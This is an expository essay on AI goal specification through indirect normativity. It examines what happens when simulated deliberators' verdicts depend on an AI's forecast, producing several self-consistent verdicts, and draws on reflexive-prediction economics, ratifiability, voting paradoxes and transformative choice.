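# Letting simulated deliberators choose among their own self-consistent verdicts

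## How can a predicted deliberation have several self-consistent verdicts?

Indirect normativity, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is an approach to specifying the goal of an artificial intelligence. Designers describe a process, usually a long human reflection under ideal conditions, and direct the AI to pursue whatever that process would conclude, rather than writing down what the AI should value. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* explains the motive: a person's preferences over possible worlds probably have no simple description, and she would not know the description if there were one, but she can still define the value of a world as how good she would judge it to be after reflecting on it under ideal conditions.

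In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) turned the approach into a specification. It defines the AI's goal using whatever values an emulated human (a computer model detailed enough to think as that person would) would eventually settle on in a hypothetical environment with access to very large resources. The output may be a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible world, or just the definition of a single number that the AI tries to make as large as it can. Christiano did not consider this an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, but claimed it was the first precise specification that Christiano knew of for a goal that would not obviously end terribly if an AI pursued it without further restrictions.

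The AI in this scheme never runs the deliberation, because the hypothetical environment can give its inhabitants more time and computing power than any physical machine has. Instead, the AI has to reason about what the deliberation would probably conclude, like a mathematician estimating a number that she can define exactly but has no way to compute. The hope is that people can already say something about what such a process would conclude, in which case an AI at least as capable as people can too. The simulated humans whose conclusion defines the goal are the *deliberators*, their conclusion is the *verdict*, and the AI, or the part of it that forecasts the verdict, is the *predictor*.

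QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval), which Leake and Persson formalized at the alignment research group Orthogonal, is a later specification of the same kind. It starts from a question stored as a string of bits on a real computer. It then considers the world that would have followed if a different string, such as a request for a good scoring of actions, had been stored instead. The reply found in that world's future is interpreted as a piece of mathematics that gives each action open to the AI a score between 0 and 1. Evaluating the scores exactly would require summing over hypotheses about the physics and history of the whole universe, so the AI guesses at them and chooses an action it expects to score well.

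### When the forecast enters the deliberation

Prediction is harmless in such a scheme as long as the deliberators reach the same verdict whatever the AI predicts, but they may not. They know what their verdict is for, and with enough resources they may be able to work out something about the AI that will act on it, including what it predicts they will say. Suppose for now that they know the forecast, which may then influence their verdict. For example, a group that learns it will endorse some principle may take this as evidence that the principle survives scrutiny, and stop looking for objections sooner.

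The *reaction map* *g* records this dependence. It takes each possible forecast *s* to the verdict *g*(*s*) that the deliberators reach if the predictor forecasts *s*. A *self-consistent verdict* is a fixed point, a forecast *s* with *g*(*s*) = *s*. If the predictor forecasts such a verdict, the deliberators reach it. Any other forecast proves false because the deliberators know about it.

Social scientists encountered the same structure long before anyone proposed defining an AI's goal by a deliberation. In a 1928 thesis, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a forecast can make it wrong. People react to the published number, and their reaction changes the outcome. If the forecaster allows for this reaction and publishes a corrected number, people react to the correction too, and the regress continues without end.

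Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon, in a 1954 paper on election polls that influence the election, both answered the argument. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, sets out Grunberg and Modigliani's model of the market for a typical commodity. Suppliers act on the price they expect, and their expectation depends on the published forecast *P*, so the resulting price is a function of the forecast, *p* = *R*(*P*). A correct public prediction is a value *P*\* with *R*(*P*\*) = *P*\*. Both papers used a theorem of the topologist L. E. J. Brouwer to show that such a value exists whenever the variables are bounded and the functions connecting them are continuous (free of jumps).

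The proof is short when the verdict is a single number between 0 and 1. The difference *g*(*s*) − *s* is at least zero at *s* = 0, because no verdict lies below 0, and at most zero at *s* = 1, because no verdict lies above 1. Because the difference is continuous, it must equal zero for some *s* from 0 to 1, where *g*(*s*) = *s*. On a graph, this is a point where the reaction map meets the diagonal line on which forecast and verdict agree.

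At least one self-consistent verdict is sure to exist if verdicts vary smoothly within fixed bounds, and both conditions matter. If the deliberators have only two policies to choose from and always adopt the one the predictor does not forecast, no forecast can come true. The result also does not carry over to every richer setting in economics. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a general model of exchange under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may fail to exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

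The proof does not limit the number of self-consistent verdicts, since the graph may meet the diagonal once or many times. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, considers oracles, AI systems that only answer questions, and describes the problem with self-consistent answers as "not existence but multiplicity". In Heitzig's example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors read the answer too, and it affects how much effort and money go into the firm. Heitzig constructs a reaction map under which announcing 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 makes the announced figure the true probability.

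The number of fixed points depends on how strongly the verdict follows the forecast. Between two fixed points the verdict rises by exactly as much as the forecast, so the slope of the reaction map must be at least 1 somewhere between them. If the slope stays below 1 everywhere, there is only one fixed point. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same, and gives traffic jams and bank runs as the respective typical cases. Deliberators who react against a forecast resemble hermits. If a council decides to be generous when it hears that it will be stingy, its reaction map slopes downward and it has only one self-consistent verdict. Several verdicts can arise only among deliberators who move towards the forecast, as depositors do when a rumour that their bank will fail leads them to withdraw their money.

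### A council with three correct forecasts

A small invented case shows all of this with numbers. A council of deliberators has to decide what share *s* of resources to set aside for later generations, from nothing (*s* = 0) to everything (*s* = 1). It reacts to a forecast *s* with

*g*(*s*) = 3*s*² − 2*s*³.

The formula is an illustration that is easy to work with; nobody has measured such a curve. Members might treat a forecast as a clue to how the argument will look once they have thought it through, so that the council exaggerates whatever tendency the forecast reveals. A forecast of 0.3 discourages those who favour saving, and the council sets aside 0.216. A forecast of 0.7 encourages them, and the council sets aside 0.784.

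To find the self-consistent verdicts, set 3*s*² − 2*s*³ equal to *s* and bring everything to one side:

*s*(2*s* − 1)(*s* − 1) = 0.

The solutions are 0, 0.5 and 1, which this report calls Low, Middle and High. Substitution confirms them, since *g*(0) = 0, *g*(0.5) = 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, and *g*(1) = 3 − 2 = 1. A council that expects to leave none, half or all of the resources does so.

The three differ in what happens nearby. The slope of the reaction map is 6*s*(1 − *s*), which is 0 at Low, 1.5 at Middle and 0 at High. Suppose the predictor looks for a self-consistent verdict by trial: it tries a forecast, works out how the council would react, takes that reaction as its next trial forecast, and repeats. Near a fixed point each round multiplies the remaining distance by roughly the slope. A slope between −1 and 1 shrinks the distance, and the fixed point is *stable*. A slope outside that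 range enlarges it, and the fixed point is *unstable*. Two starting points on either side of Middle show the effect:

| Round | Starting from 0.45 | Starting from 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.425 | 0.575 |
| 2 | 0.389 | 0.611 |
| 3 | 0.336 | 0.664 |
| 4 | 0.263 | 0.737 |
| 5 | 0.171 | 0.829 |
| 6 | 0.077 | 0.923 |
| 7 | 0.017 | 0.983 |
| 8 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

In the first round the distance from Middle grows from 0.05 to about 0.075, a factor of 1.5, as expected from the slope. After eight rounds one search is very close to Low and the other is very close to High. All starting points below 0.5 lead to Low, and all those above it lead to High. These two ranges are the *basins* of the stable fixed points, and Middle is the boundary between them. Heitzig's startup example has the same structure. The slopes are about 0.49 at 0.1, 1.17 at 0.8 and 0.79 at 0.9, so 0.8 is the unstable fixed point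 and separates the basins of the other two.

Middle is as true as the other verdicts, even though it is unstable. Instability describes what happens to a slightly wrong trial forecast when the predictor keeps adjusting it in this way. A predictor that forecasts exactly 0.5 is exactly right. A predictor that solves the equation by algebra finds Middle as easily as the others, and one that starts its search by testing the midpoint of the interval finds Middle before the others.

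In a 1963 article on reflexive predictions, Roger Buck confused the existence of a correct public prediction with convergence to it. He took the 1954 theorem to mean that a correct public prediction is possible provided that successive corrections to failed forecasts converge. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, replied that he had misunderstood their theorem, which concerns whether a correct prediction exists. Corrections can fail to converge even when one does. If a council always responds to a forecast *s* with 1 − *s*, the forecast 0.5 is correct, but a forecaster who starts at 0.3 and changes each forecast to match the last response will alternate between 0.3 and 0.7 forever.

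The number of self-consistent verdicts also depends on how much weight the deliberators give the forecast. Palacio-Vera points out that in Grunberg and Modigliani's market, the correct prediction depends on how strongly suppliers believe it, so the forecaster has to know this as well as everything else about the market. Suppose the council would set aside 0.3 without a forecast, and that its verdict is the equally weighted average of 0.3 and *g*(*s*). The steepest slope of the averaged map is 0.75, so Low, Middle and High disappear and one self-consistent verdict remains, at about 0.204. The original map's slope never exceeds 1.5, so any weight on the forecast below two thirds leaves a single self-consistent verdict and the deliberators have no choice to make.

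### Why accuracy cannot choose

For a council that does react with *g*, the predictor has three forecasts that would each come true. For example, the council sets nothing aside if the predictor forecasts Low and everything aside if it forecasts High, so either forecast has no error. A test that compares forecast with verdict gives all three forecasts a perfect score, even though the difference between Low and High is, for later generations, as large as the decision allows.

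The council's predictor may know the reaction map perfectly and still not know what the verdict will be, because the verdict depends on the forecast. This differs from ordinary uncertainty, such as whether it will rain, which better instruments might resolve. Christiano aimed to specify a goal precisely. A definition that includes the forecast in the deliberation specifies the map from forecasts to verdicts, but when that map has three fixed points, the definition does not determine which of them is the goal.

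Allowing for small errors does not help. If the predictor forecasts 0.51, just off Middle, the council sets aside about 0.515 and the forecast misses by 0.005. If it forecasts 0.01, just off Low, the council sets aside almost nothing and the forecast misses by nearly 0.01. If anything, forecasts near the unstable verdict therefore fall within the allowed error more easily than those near the stable ones.

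When the forecast is a probability, a score can favor some self-consistent forecasts over others, because some leave more to chance. If an event has probability *p* and the forecast is also *p*, the expected squared error is *p*(1 − *p*). For Heitzig's startup, this is 0.09 at 0.1, 0.16 at 0.8 and 0.09 at 0.9. The score therefore rules out 0.8, but 0.9 beats it only because success is then more certain, and a firm that will probably fail scores the same as one that will probably thrive. Such scores may not even lead to a self-consistent forecast. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a post on the Alignment Forum, shows that for every standard scoring rule that normally rewards honest forecasts, there is some reaction to the forecast under which a dishonest prediction gets the best score.

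Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, reaches a similar conclusion from machine learning. The 1954 papers proved that correct predictions exist without showing how to find them. Perdomo supplies an efficient method, which works even when outcomes change abruptly with the forecast, but also shows that the resulting predictor may be of little use. It can match the outcomes it helps to bring about and pass every statistical test of its calibration, yet explain none of the variation in those outcomes, while a different predictor would have brought about outcomes that it could itself forecast far better. The method also needs samples of what happened after earlier forecasts, which Christiano's scheme does not supply. Nobody ever runs the deliberators to their verdict, so the predictor must work out the reaction map by reasoning alone.

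Self-consistency is not a problem in itself. In the discussion of the Alignment Forum post, one commenter pointed out that a forecast of tomorrow's sunrise comes true without being a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the sun would have risen anyway. The reply agreed, suggested that the term should perhaps require at least two possible fixed points, and added that the case with only one is probably also safer. The council has three self-consistent verdicts, which are called *candidates* when someone has to choose among them. Each would come true if forecast, so something else has to settle the choice, such as a rule the designers fix in advance, the place where a search happens to begin, or the deliberators' own judgement.

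## What would it mean for the deliberators to rank the candidates themselves?

Accuracy gives no basis for choosing among Low, Middle and High, so an obvious alternative is to have the deliberators rank them, since their verdict is at stake. The AI would then pursue whichever candidate they ranked first. No published work appears to develop this idea, and the version here is a reconstruction from work on related problems.

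The nearest precedent is Yudkowsky's (2004) *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which proposed that an advanced AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated, interpreted as we wish that interpreted". Under this definition, people's wishes help determine the method as well as the result. For example, if a woman wishes that nobody would count what she wants when she is angry, the AI leaves it out. Having the deliberators rank the candidates would apply the same idea to a gap in the method, which doesn't settle what to do when it produces several results.

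### From a suggestion to a procedure

The procedure has four steps: the predictor finds the self-consistent verdicts, someone describes them to the rankers, the rankers order them, and the AI adopts the one ranked first. The *ranking stage* is the deliberation in which the rankers compare and order the candidates. Each step leaves some question unanswered, although the procedure looks easy for the invented council, which only has to compare three shares of resources.

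The first difficulty is deciding which candidates to list. The council's reaction map meets the diagonal at three points, but a map can also run along the diagonal. A council that accepts any forecast between 0.4 and 0.6, for example, has infinitely many candidates in that range. If verdicts are utility functions, someone also has to decide which ones count as different. Doubling every number in a utility function doesn't change which choices it recommends, so listing both versions would count the same verdict twice. In these schemes the predictor would probably draw up the list, and so would limit what the deliberators can choose.

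The candidates are easy to describe when each is a share between 0 and 1. In the scheme that Christiano specified, however, the verdict may be only the definition of a number, and the rankers may not be able to tell from it what an AI would do to make that number large. They could receive the bare definition, a forecast of the world that would result, or the arguments that led to the verdict. Even a share can be described honestly in more than one way. High leaves everything to later generations and nothing to anyone now alive, and a member who hears only the first half of that description may rank High differently from one who hears only the second.

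The deliberators also need to know what question their ranking should answer. Suppose the council would set aside 0.3 if it heard no forecast. Middle is then closest to its unprompted view, at a distance of 0.2, compared with 0.3 for Low and 0.7 for High. But High leaves the most to later generations, and Low leaves the most to people now alive. Asking which candidate is best, all things considered, leaves each member to weigh these standards. If the members weigh them differently, the procedure also needs a rule for combining their rankings.

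Adopting the winner could mean that the AI takes the top candidate directly as its goal. Self-consistency then matters only for getting onto the list, because nobody checks again whether the deliberators would reach the winner if they heard it forecast. It could also mean that the predictor forecasts the winner to the original council and waits for the council to reach it. But the reaction map describes a council that hears a bare forecast, and this council would also know that the forecast had won a ranking. If knowing this made some members suspicious and the council set aside 0.9 instead of everything, High would no longer be self-consistent.

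"Wait" is only a figure of speech, since nobody runs either stage. The ranking is one more thing that the AI has to predict.

### Who ranks?

There are at least four groups who might do the ranking, and they differ mainly in what they know.

| Rankers | Heard a forecast of the verdict? | See the candidates? | See the reasoning behind them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deliberators in each branch, after reaching their verdict | Yes, the one for their branch | Yes | Only their own |
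| Fresh copies of the deliberators | No | Yes | No |
| One panel | No | Yes | Yes, for every candidate |
| The original people, before any deliberation | No | No | No |

A *branch* is the course the deliberation takes under one particular forecast. The invented case has three branches, so the first arrangement produces three councils and three rankings. Suppose each council ranks the candidates by how close they are to its own verdict. The Low council then orders them Low, Middle, High, the High council reverses this order, and the Middle council puts Middle first and ties the other two. Whether any candidate wins depends on how the rankings are counted. Counting only first places gives a three-way tie, because each candidate has one. If a first place earns two points and a second place one, with tied candidates splitting the points for their places, Middle wins with 4 points against 2.5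 each for Low and High.

Ranking by branch is also odd because each candidate adds its own council of voters. If the reaction map met the diagonal at 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 1, three of the five councils would favour setting aside a tenth or less, and they could outvote the other two. But all five councils consist of the same people. The low verdicts would have a majority because of where the map happens to meet the diagonal, which isn't evidence that more people or better arguments support them.

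The branch councils may also have lost some of the values they would need for a fair comparison. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, a 2015 post about processes that stop once they satisfy their own standards, gives the example of someone trying to reconcile preserving human cultures with individual freedom. Dropping one value makes the task much easier, and a dropped value is unlikely to come back. A council that reached Low by giving up its concern for later generations would no longer have that concern when it ranked High.

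Fresh copies avoid this, since they start with the deliberators' original values. They see Low, Middle and High without having heard a forecast of any of them. If they would set aside 0.3 on their own and prefer candidates closer to that figure, they rank Middle first, Low second and High last. But these copies already have an answer, 0.3, which is not a candidate because it is not self-consistent. Replacing their considered view with the nearest self-consistent verdict seems hard to justify if the AI could use the view itself. An alternative to ranking is to keep forecasts from the deliberators altogether, and the fresh copies come close to that. Their ranking has a clearer purpose if they have not deliberated far enough to name a share but can compare the three candidates.

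A single panel knows the most, because it can read the discussion in every branch and find where they diverged. Suppose all three councils considered the same case for saving, but the Low council took its forecast as a sign that the case would fail and stopped there. The High council kept going and noticed that most of the people who will ever live may not have been born yet. A panel that finds this persuasive ranks High first, then Middle, then Low, for a reason the Low council never examined. But if the transcripts differ only in how the members responded to the forecast, the panel learns little from them about which verdict is better.

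Reading everything is risky too. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* warns that someone exploring a possible future could become so taken with it that she discards her earlier objections. Each transcript was produced by deliberators with enormous resources who ended up convinced, and a panel that reads High's last may end up convinced of High. The designers would have to decide the reading order, the time allowed and whether members may confer, and any of these could change the result.

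In the last arrangement, the original people write down a ranking principle before any deliberation begins. They do not know that the candidates will be Low, Middle and High, so they cannot shape the principle to favour one of them. High wins if they choose "prefer the verdict that leaves most to later generations", Middle wins if they choose "prefer the verdict that divides resources most evenly between present and future people", and Low wins if they choose "prefer the verdict that requires least of people now alive". They may also write a principle that doesn't settle the choice. For example, "never leave later generations with nothing" rules out Low but doesn't rank Middle and High. A ranking principle written in advance is like a rule fixed by the designers, except that it comes from the people whose values the scheme is supposed to serve.

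### The argument from the deliberators' authority

The case for a ranking starts from the reason for consulting the deliberators. If the value of a world is how good people would judge it after ideal reflection, then the verdict matters because it expresses their judgement. The designers asked the deliberators whether to leave later generations nothing or everything because they did not trust their own answer. A tie between Low and High looks like another such question, and settling it by other means would take back part of what the designers delegated. The Arbital essay similarly argues that people can delegate the understanding of decision theory, the study of how to choose between actions, to AI, and its definition of value leaves open how an AI should understand the expected value of a world given an action.

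Any other way of choosing relies on a preference that doesn't come from the deliberators. A designer who instructs the AI to take the candidate closest to current practice favours Low if the present generation saves little. If the designers give no instruction, the result may depend on where the predictor starts its search, so a setting that an engineer chose for convenience could determine whether later generations receive anything. A predictor that selects deliberately is more worrying, because when verdicts are definitions of a number to be made large, it could pick the definition whose number is easiest to raise, whatever the deliberators would think of the outcome. Even drawing lots isn't neutral, because it gives Low one chance in three, and whether that risk is acceptable depends on what people owe to the future.

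The deliberators may also find ranking easier than the first deliberation, because they only have to compare a few finished verdicts instead of producing one from an immense range of possibilities. Three candidates, for example, form only three pairs. Someone who could not write down a general rule for dividing an estate fairly may still see at once that one of three wills is worse than the others. Rankers can also inspect the consequences of each finished verdict, whereas members of the first council may have argued about saving without picturing a world in which nobody had saved.

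How much this helps depends on what makes the first task hard. Checking a solution to an equation is easier than finding one because arithmetic provides a test that does not depend on the checker's opinion. The rankers have no such test for utility functions. A short list removes much of the difficulty if the council struggled because there were too many possible verdicts to search. But if its members could not decide how much later generations matter, they will face the same difficulty when they compare Low with High.

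The argument from authority is also weaker than it seems, because the designers still choose who ranks the candidates. In the invented case, fresh copies who prefer what is closest to 0.3 put Middle first, while a panel that accepts the argument about unborn people puts High first. The groups also have different claims to authority. The scheme trusts people because they have reflected for a long time under ideal conditions. The branch councils have done so, but a forecast influenced each of them, and the fresh copies are free of that influence only because they have not been through the same reflection. Letting the original people set the ranking principle gives the decision to those who have reflected least. But they would only be choosing among verdicts that each survived a long deliberation, so their mistakes could do less damage than if they chose a verdict from scratch.

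### If they could not decide, how can they rank?

One objection is that the candidates exist only because the deliberators' judgement did not settle the matter. A council with a firm view would reach the same verdict whatever it heard, and even a moderately independent one would have a single self-consistent verdict. Several candidates therefore suggest that the deliberators are heavily influenced by what they hear, yet under the proposal these same people would choose among them. Yudkowsky's definition would not leave the choice to them, because it counts people's wishes only where "the extrapolation converges rather than diverges", and Low and High are about as far apart as two extrapolations of the same people can be.

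The reply is that a council can fail to settle a question and still have a view about the possible answers. In Palacio-Vera's example of a bank run, depositors withdraw their money if they expect a run and leave it where it is if they expect calm, yet nearly all of them would prefer the bank to survive and would vote for that outcome. Their behaviour depends on the forecast because each person's best action depends on what the others do. Similarly, if every council member is willing to give up resources for later generations provided the others do too, the council may save nothing when it hears Low and everything when it hears High, even though all its members rank High first.

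The reply is weaker when the members follow the forecast because they take it as evidence about where the argument leads. They may stop doing this once they see the list of candidates, since they learn from it that forecasts of Low and High would both have come true. The forecast they were given was therefore no guide to the merits of saving. Members who understand this can return to their own opinion and rank by it. But deliberators with vast resources might have worked this out during the first deliberation. They would then have given the forecast less weight, and there might have been only one candidate.

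The objection still applies fully to a council whose members see no more reason to save than not to and use the forecast as a public coin toss, because they have no preference for a ranking to reveal. Yet such a council can have the same reaction map as one whose members all want High but will not save alone. A predictor that knows only the reaction map can list the three candidates for either council, but it cannot tell whether the council has a ranking to give.

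## Would each group of deliberators simply prefer its own verdict?

When all three branch councils rank the candidates, each may rank its own verdict first. This will happen if every council ranks them by how close they are to its own verdict, but the reaction map doesn't require councils to rank that way. The map contains no information about whether a council that has set everything aside would rather have heard a different forecast and set aside half.

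Reaching a verdict is therefore different from preferring it. The council reaches Low if it sets aside nothing when the predictor forecasts nothing. It prefers Low if, having done so, it ranks Low above Middle and High. The members reach a verdict by deciding what to set aside with the forecast held fixed, but when they rank the verdicts they compare three complete courses of events, each with its own forecast and verdict.

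Whether a council prefers the verdict it reaches depends on why the forecast influences it. Suppose each member would gladly give half of what she controls, but only if the others do too. A council that hears Low then keeps everything, but may still wish the predictor had forecast Middle. If the members instead take the forecast as evidence about the merits of saving, those who hear Low rank it first for the same reason they reached it.

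### Two sets of rankings

Two invented sets of rankings show how much depends on this. Each council ranks separately, and for now nobody forecasts the rankings to them. In the first set, the forecast has changed what the members believe about saving, and every council favours its own verdict:

| Branch | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Middle | High |
| Middle | Middle | High | Low |
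| High | High | Low | Middle |

The High council ranks Low above Middle, which may look odd because Middle gives later generations more. Its members might believe that later generations need one very large project, such as moving people off a dying planet, and that half the resources would not be enough for it. If the project can't go ahead, they would rather people now alive had everything. The Middle council wants an even split. If it can't have one, it would favour later generations, because they have no say in the decision.

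Comparing the candidates in pairs doesn't produce a winner. The Low and High councils both rank Low above Middle, so Low beats Middle by two votes to one. Middle beats High by the same margin, and High beats Low. Each council's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. Holding the votes one after another hides the cycle without removing it. If the councils first choose between Low and Middle and then compare the winner with High, High wins. If they start with Middle and High, Low wins, and if they start with High and Low, Middle wins. The candidate left out of the first vote always wins, so whoever sets the order can choose the result.

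In the second set, the councils consist of members who want to share but won't do it alone:

| Branch | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Middle | Low | High |
| Middle | Middle | High | Low |
| High | Middle | High | Low |

The reaction map is the same as before, and the three councils still reach verdicts of nothing, half and everything. But all three, including the two that reached Low and High, rank Middle first, so it beats each of the others by three votes to none. The proposal works here as its supporters would hope, because ranking reveals a shared view that the deliberators' separate verdicts concealed.

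### What it costs to choose an unstable verdict

Middle is also the unstable candidate. Whether this matters depends on how the AI adopts the winner. If the AI takes an even split directly as its goal, the instability doesn't matter, because the council doesn't have to reach Middle again. But if the predictor has to forecast Middle and let the council reach it, a small error can matter a great deal.

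A single forecast of 0.51 does little harm, but a predictor that keeps correcting its forecast to match the reaction magnifies the error. After twelve rounds of correction, 0.51 becomes about 0.999 and 0.49 becomes about 0.001. Although all three councils ranked Middle first, they get High if the initial forecast is one hundredth too high and Low if it is one hundredth too low.

A mistake about the council can cause similar trouble. Suppose that for forecasts near one half, the council sets aside 0.02 more than the predictor believes. A forecast of 0.5 then leads to 0.52, and the middle self-consistent verdict drops from 0.5 to about 0.46, even though the council has become more generous. The councils have therefore voted for an even split that was not actually self-consistent.

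### Ratifiable choices

Decision theorists have studied similar problems, in which a person's choice is evidence of what someone has already predicted about her. *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1978) gives a well-known example. A man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death will come for him the next day. Death will go to whichever city his appointment book names, and the book is based on a very reliable prediction of where the man will be. If the man decides to flee to Aleppo, his decision is evidence that the book names Aleppo, which gives him a reason to stay, but deciding to stay is evidence that the book names Damascus, which gives him a reason to flee.

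In 1983 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a test that neither choice passes. As Halpern (2018), in *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts*, reports, Jeffrey suggested choosing what would be best for "the person you expect to be when you will have chosen", and called such an act *ratifiable*. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, makes this precise. Let *U*(*B* | *A*) be the expected utility of act *B*, calculated with the probabilities the agent would have if she learned that she was going to do *A*. Then *A* is ratifiable if

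*U*(*A* | *A*) ≥ *U*(*B* | *A*) for every alternative *B*.

The man in Damascus has no ratifiable choice. He resembles a council that always does the opposite of what the predictor forecasts and so has no self-consistent verdict. The council with three candidates is closer to a case that Skyrms calls the Nice Demon. A demon predicts which of two acts an agent will choose and arranges for her to receive 1 if it correctly predicts Act 1, 2 if it correctly predicts Act 2, and nothing if it is wrong. She is certain that it will be right.

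Both acts are ratifiable. An agent who has settled on Act 1 believes that the demon predicted it, so Act 1 is worth 1 to her and switching is worth nothing. She would still rather be an agent who settles on Act 2 and receives 2. She is in the same position as a Low council that ranks Middle first. Ratifiability is therefore the counterpart of reaching a verdict. A ratifiable act is the best response to the prediction that goes with it, but the agent may still prefer another combination of act and prediction.

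An agent with several ratifiable acts needs a further rule to choose among them, and the blog post *Back to ratificationism?* describes two. Under the first, she chooses the ratifiable act with the highest expected utility by her present probabilities. Under the second, she calculates each ratifiable act's expected utility on the supposition that she chooses it, and picks the highest. The rules can give different results. In Skyrms's example, the agent starts out 90 percent confident that the demon predicted Act 1. By her present probabilities, Act 1 has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and Act 2 has 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so she chooses Act 1 under the first rule. Under the second, the expected utilities are 1 for Act 1 and 2 for Act 2, so she chooses Act 2.

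Present probabilities would be a poor guide for the councils, because the choice would then depend on which forecast the deliberators expected. A council that was confident of hearing Low would choose Low even if all its members preferred Middle. The other rule fits the ranking stage better, because under it the councils value each candidate on the supposition that the predictor forecasts it and the council reaches it. With the unanimous rankings, this rule selects Middle. In the Nice Demon, the agent can compare 2 with 1 because she values the rewards in the same way whichever act she chooses. But when each council favours its own verdict, there is no shared scale for comparing the Low council's opinion of Low with the High council's opinion of High.

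A good choice may also be hard to reach gradually. In Skyrms's model, a person works out which act looks best, becomes slightly more confident that she will choose it, and then recalculates the expected utilities. In the Nice Demon, the two acts look equally good when she is two thirds confident of Act 1. If she starts out more confident than that, she ends up choosing Act 1, although Act 2 is worth twice as much. *Back to ratificationism?* notes that a rule that takes the agent straight to the best stable point generally does better. Likewise, a predictor looking for Middle would do better to solve for it directly than to approach it by gradual correction.

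Considering only ratifiable acts can also rule out something better. *Back to ratificationism?* illustrates this objection, from Skyrms, with a black box and a white box. If the predictor expects the agent to open the black box, it contains two dollars and the white one contains a million. If the predictor expects her to open the white box, it contains one dollar and the black one contains a thousand. She can also leave both closed and receive one cent, and if the predictor expects that, both boxes are empty. Whichever box she decides to open, she then expects the other to hold more. Leaving both closed is therefore the only ratifiable act, yet opening either box would give her at least a dollar if the predictor expected it. The council could face the same problem if every member thought that setting aside 0.3 was better than Low, Middle or High. Because 0.3 is not self-consistent, it would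 not be among the candidates they rank, so they could not choose it.

Halpern notes that philosophers still disagree about whether people should always choose ratifiable acts. Some have recently turned to "graded ratifiability", which treats ratifiability as a matter of degree. Spencer (2023) objects in *Can It Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best?* that this conflicts with the platitude that it is always rational for someone to choose what she knows to be her best option. A ranking procedure that gave extra credit to stable verdicts would have a similar difficulty, because it might select Low or High over Middle even though every council thought Middle was best. Stability can be a reason to worry about how the AI will carry out a choice, but it isn't evidence that the choice is good.

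*Decision-theoretic paradoxes as voting paradoxes* (Briggs 2010) comes closest to the idea of branches that vote. It treats a decision rule as a voting rule whose voters are the agent's possible future selves. On this view, the cases that trouble decision theories have the structure of voting paradoxes, and no rule can do everything people want from it. But in most decisions the future selves agree, and every plausible rule gives the same answer. The two sets of council rankings show the same contrast between disagreement and agreement.

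In an online discussion of Briggs's paper, one commenter objected that choosing for the person you will become could justify taking an addictive drug. Another replied that Briggs was mainly concerned with choices that change what the agent believes, not what she wants. This answers the objection, but it also limits how far Briggs's argument applies to branches, because a forecast may change the deliberators' values as well as their beliefs.

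### When the choice changes the chooser

Philosophers have also considered how a person should make a decision that will change her values. L. A. Paul's well-known example is becoming a parent, which can change what a person cares about in ways she can't fully appreciate beforehand. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) builds on work by Paul and Krister Bykvist and asks whether such a decision should be based on a person's present values, those she will have later, or some combination.

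Three of Pettigrew's cases correspond to different patterns of branch rankings. In one, Aneri is choosing between training as a police officer and working in conservation. She values self-direction slightly less than conformity, and conservation suits her present values better. But police work would probably lead her to value conformity more and then find the job satisfying. Either career may turn her into someone who is content with it, just as each council may favour its own verdict.

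Deliberators could also prefer a verdict other than their own. Suppose Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards so much that she would think the book poor and wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards, know that the book would have met them, and wish she had written it. Similarly, a Low council might be ashamed of having saved nothing and rank High first, while a High council that had given up everything might rank Low first, so the two would still disagree.

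Deborah has a virus that would give any child she conceived now a very high chance of an aggressive cancer at around the age of forty. If she waits three months, the risk will be gone. But if she conceives now, she will probably love the child too much to wish she had had a different, healthier one. Her later gladness seems a poor reason not to wait, because it would come from her attachment to whichever child she had. A council's approval of its own verdict may be equally weak evidence for that verdict. If hearing a forecast of Low would have led almost any council to approve of Low, then the Low council's approval mainly shows that it heard that forecast.

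Pettigrew's solution combines the utilities of a person's past, present and future selves in a weighted average. Part of this applies to the branch councils, since each has views about all three candidates and a weighted average is one way to combine them. But the reasons for including a future self apply less easily. Aneri's later self has a claim to be heard because she will have to do the job that Aneri chooses now. The Low council won't live in the world that the AI creates, and nobody has to run the council at all, so its claim to be heard must come from the quality of its deliberation.

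The branches also have no equivalent of a present self. Aneri has to decide with the values she has now, even if she gives weight to others. The three councils are alternatives, and none comes before the others. The people who existed before the deliberation could serve as the present self, but then they would decide how more reflective versions of themselves get a say.

The same difficulty arises for idealizing subjectivism, the view that something is valuable for a person if she would value it after some ideal process of reflection. There are many such processes, and they may lead the same person to different values. Even the order in which she reads two books could change the result. She could choose a process by a standard that doesn't depend on her own attitudes, such as having all the relevant information, but even complete information may not settle how much one value should count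 against another. If she relies on her present attitudes, they may conflict or be mistaken, which is why she wanted to reflect. If she relies on the attitudes she would have after reflection, she first has to know which process of reflection to use.

Her approval of a process doesn't help if the process itself produced that approval. Someone who has come to value only wealth will probably approve of whatever taught her to value it, so very different processes could all pass this test. The branches are an especially simple case of this problem. They contain the same people with the same resources and start to differ only because they hear different forecasts. If each council says its own deliberation went well, that gives no reason to trust one over another.

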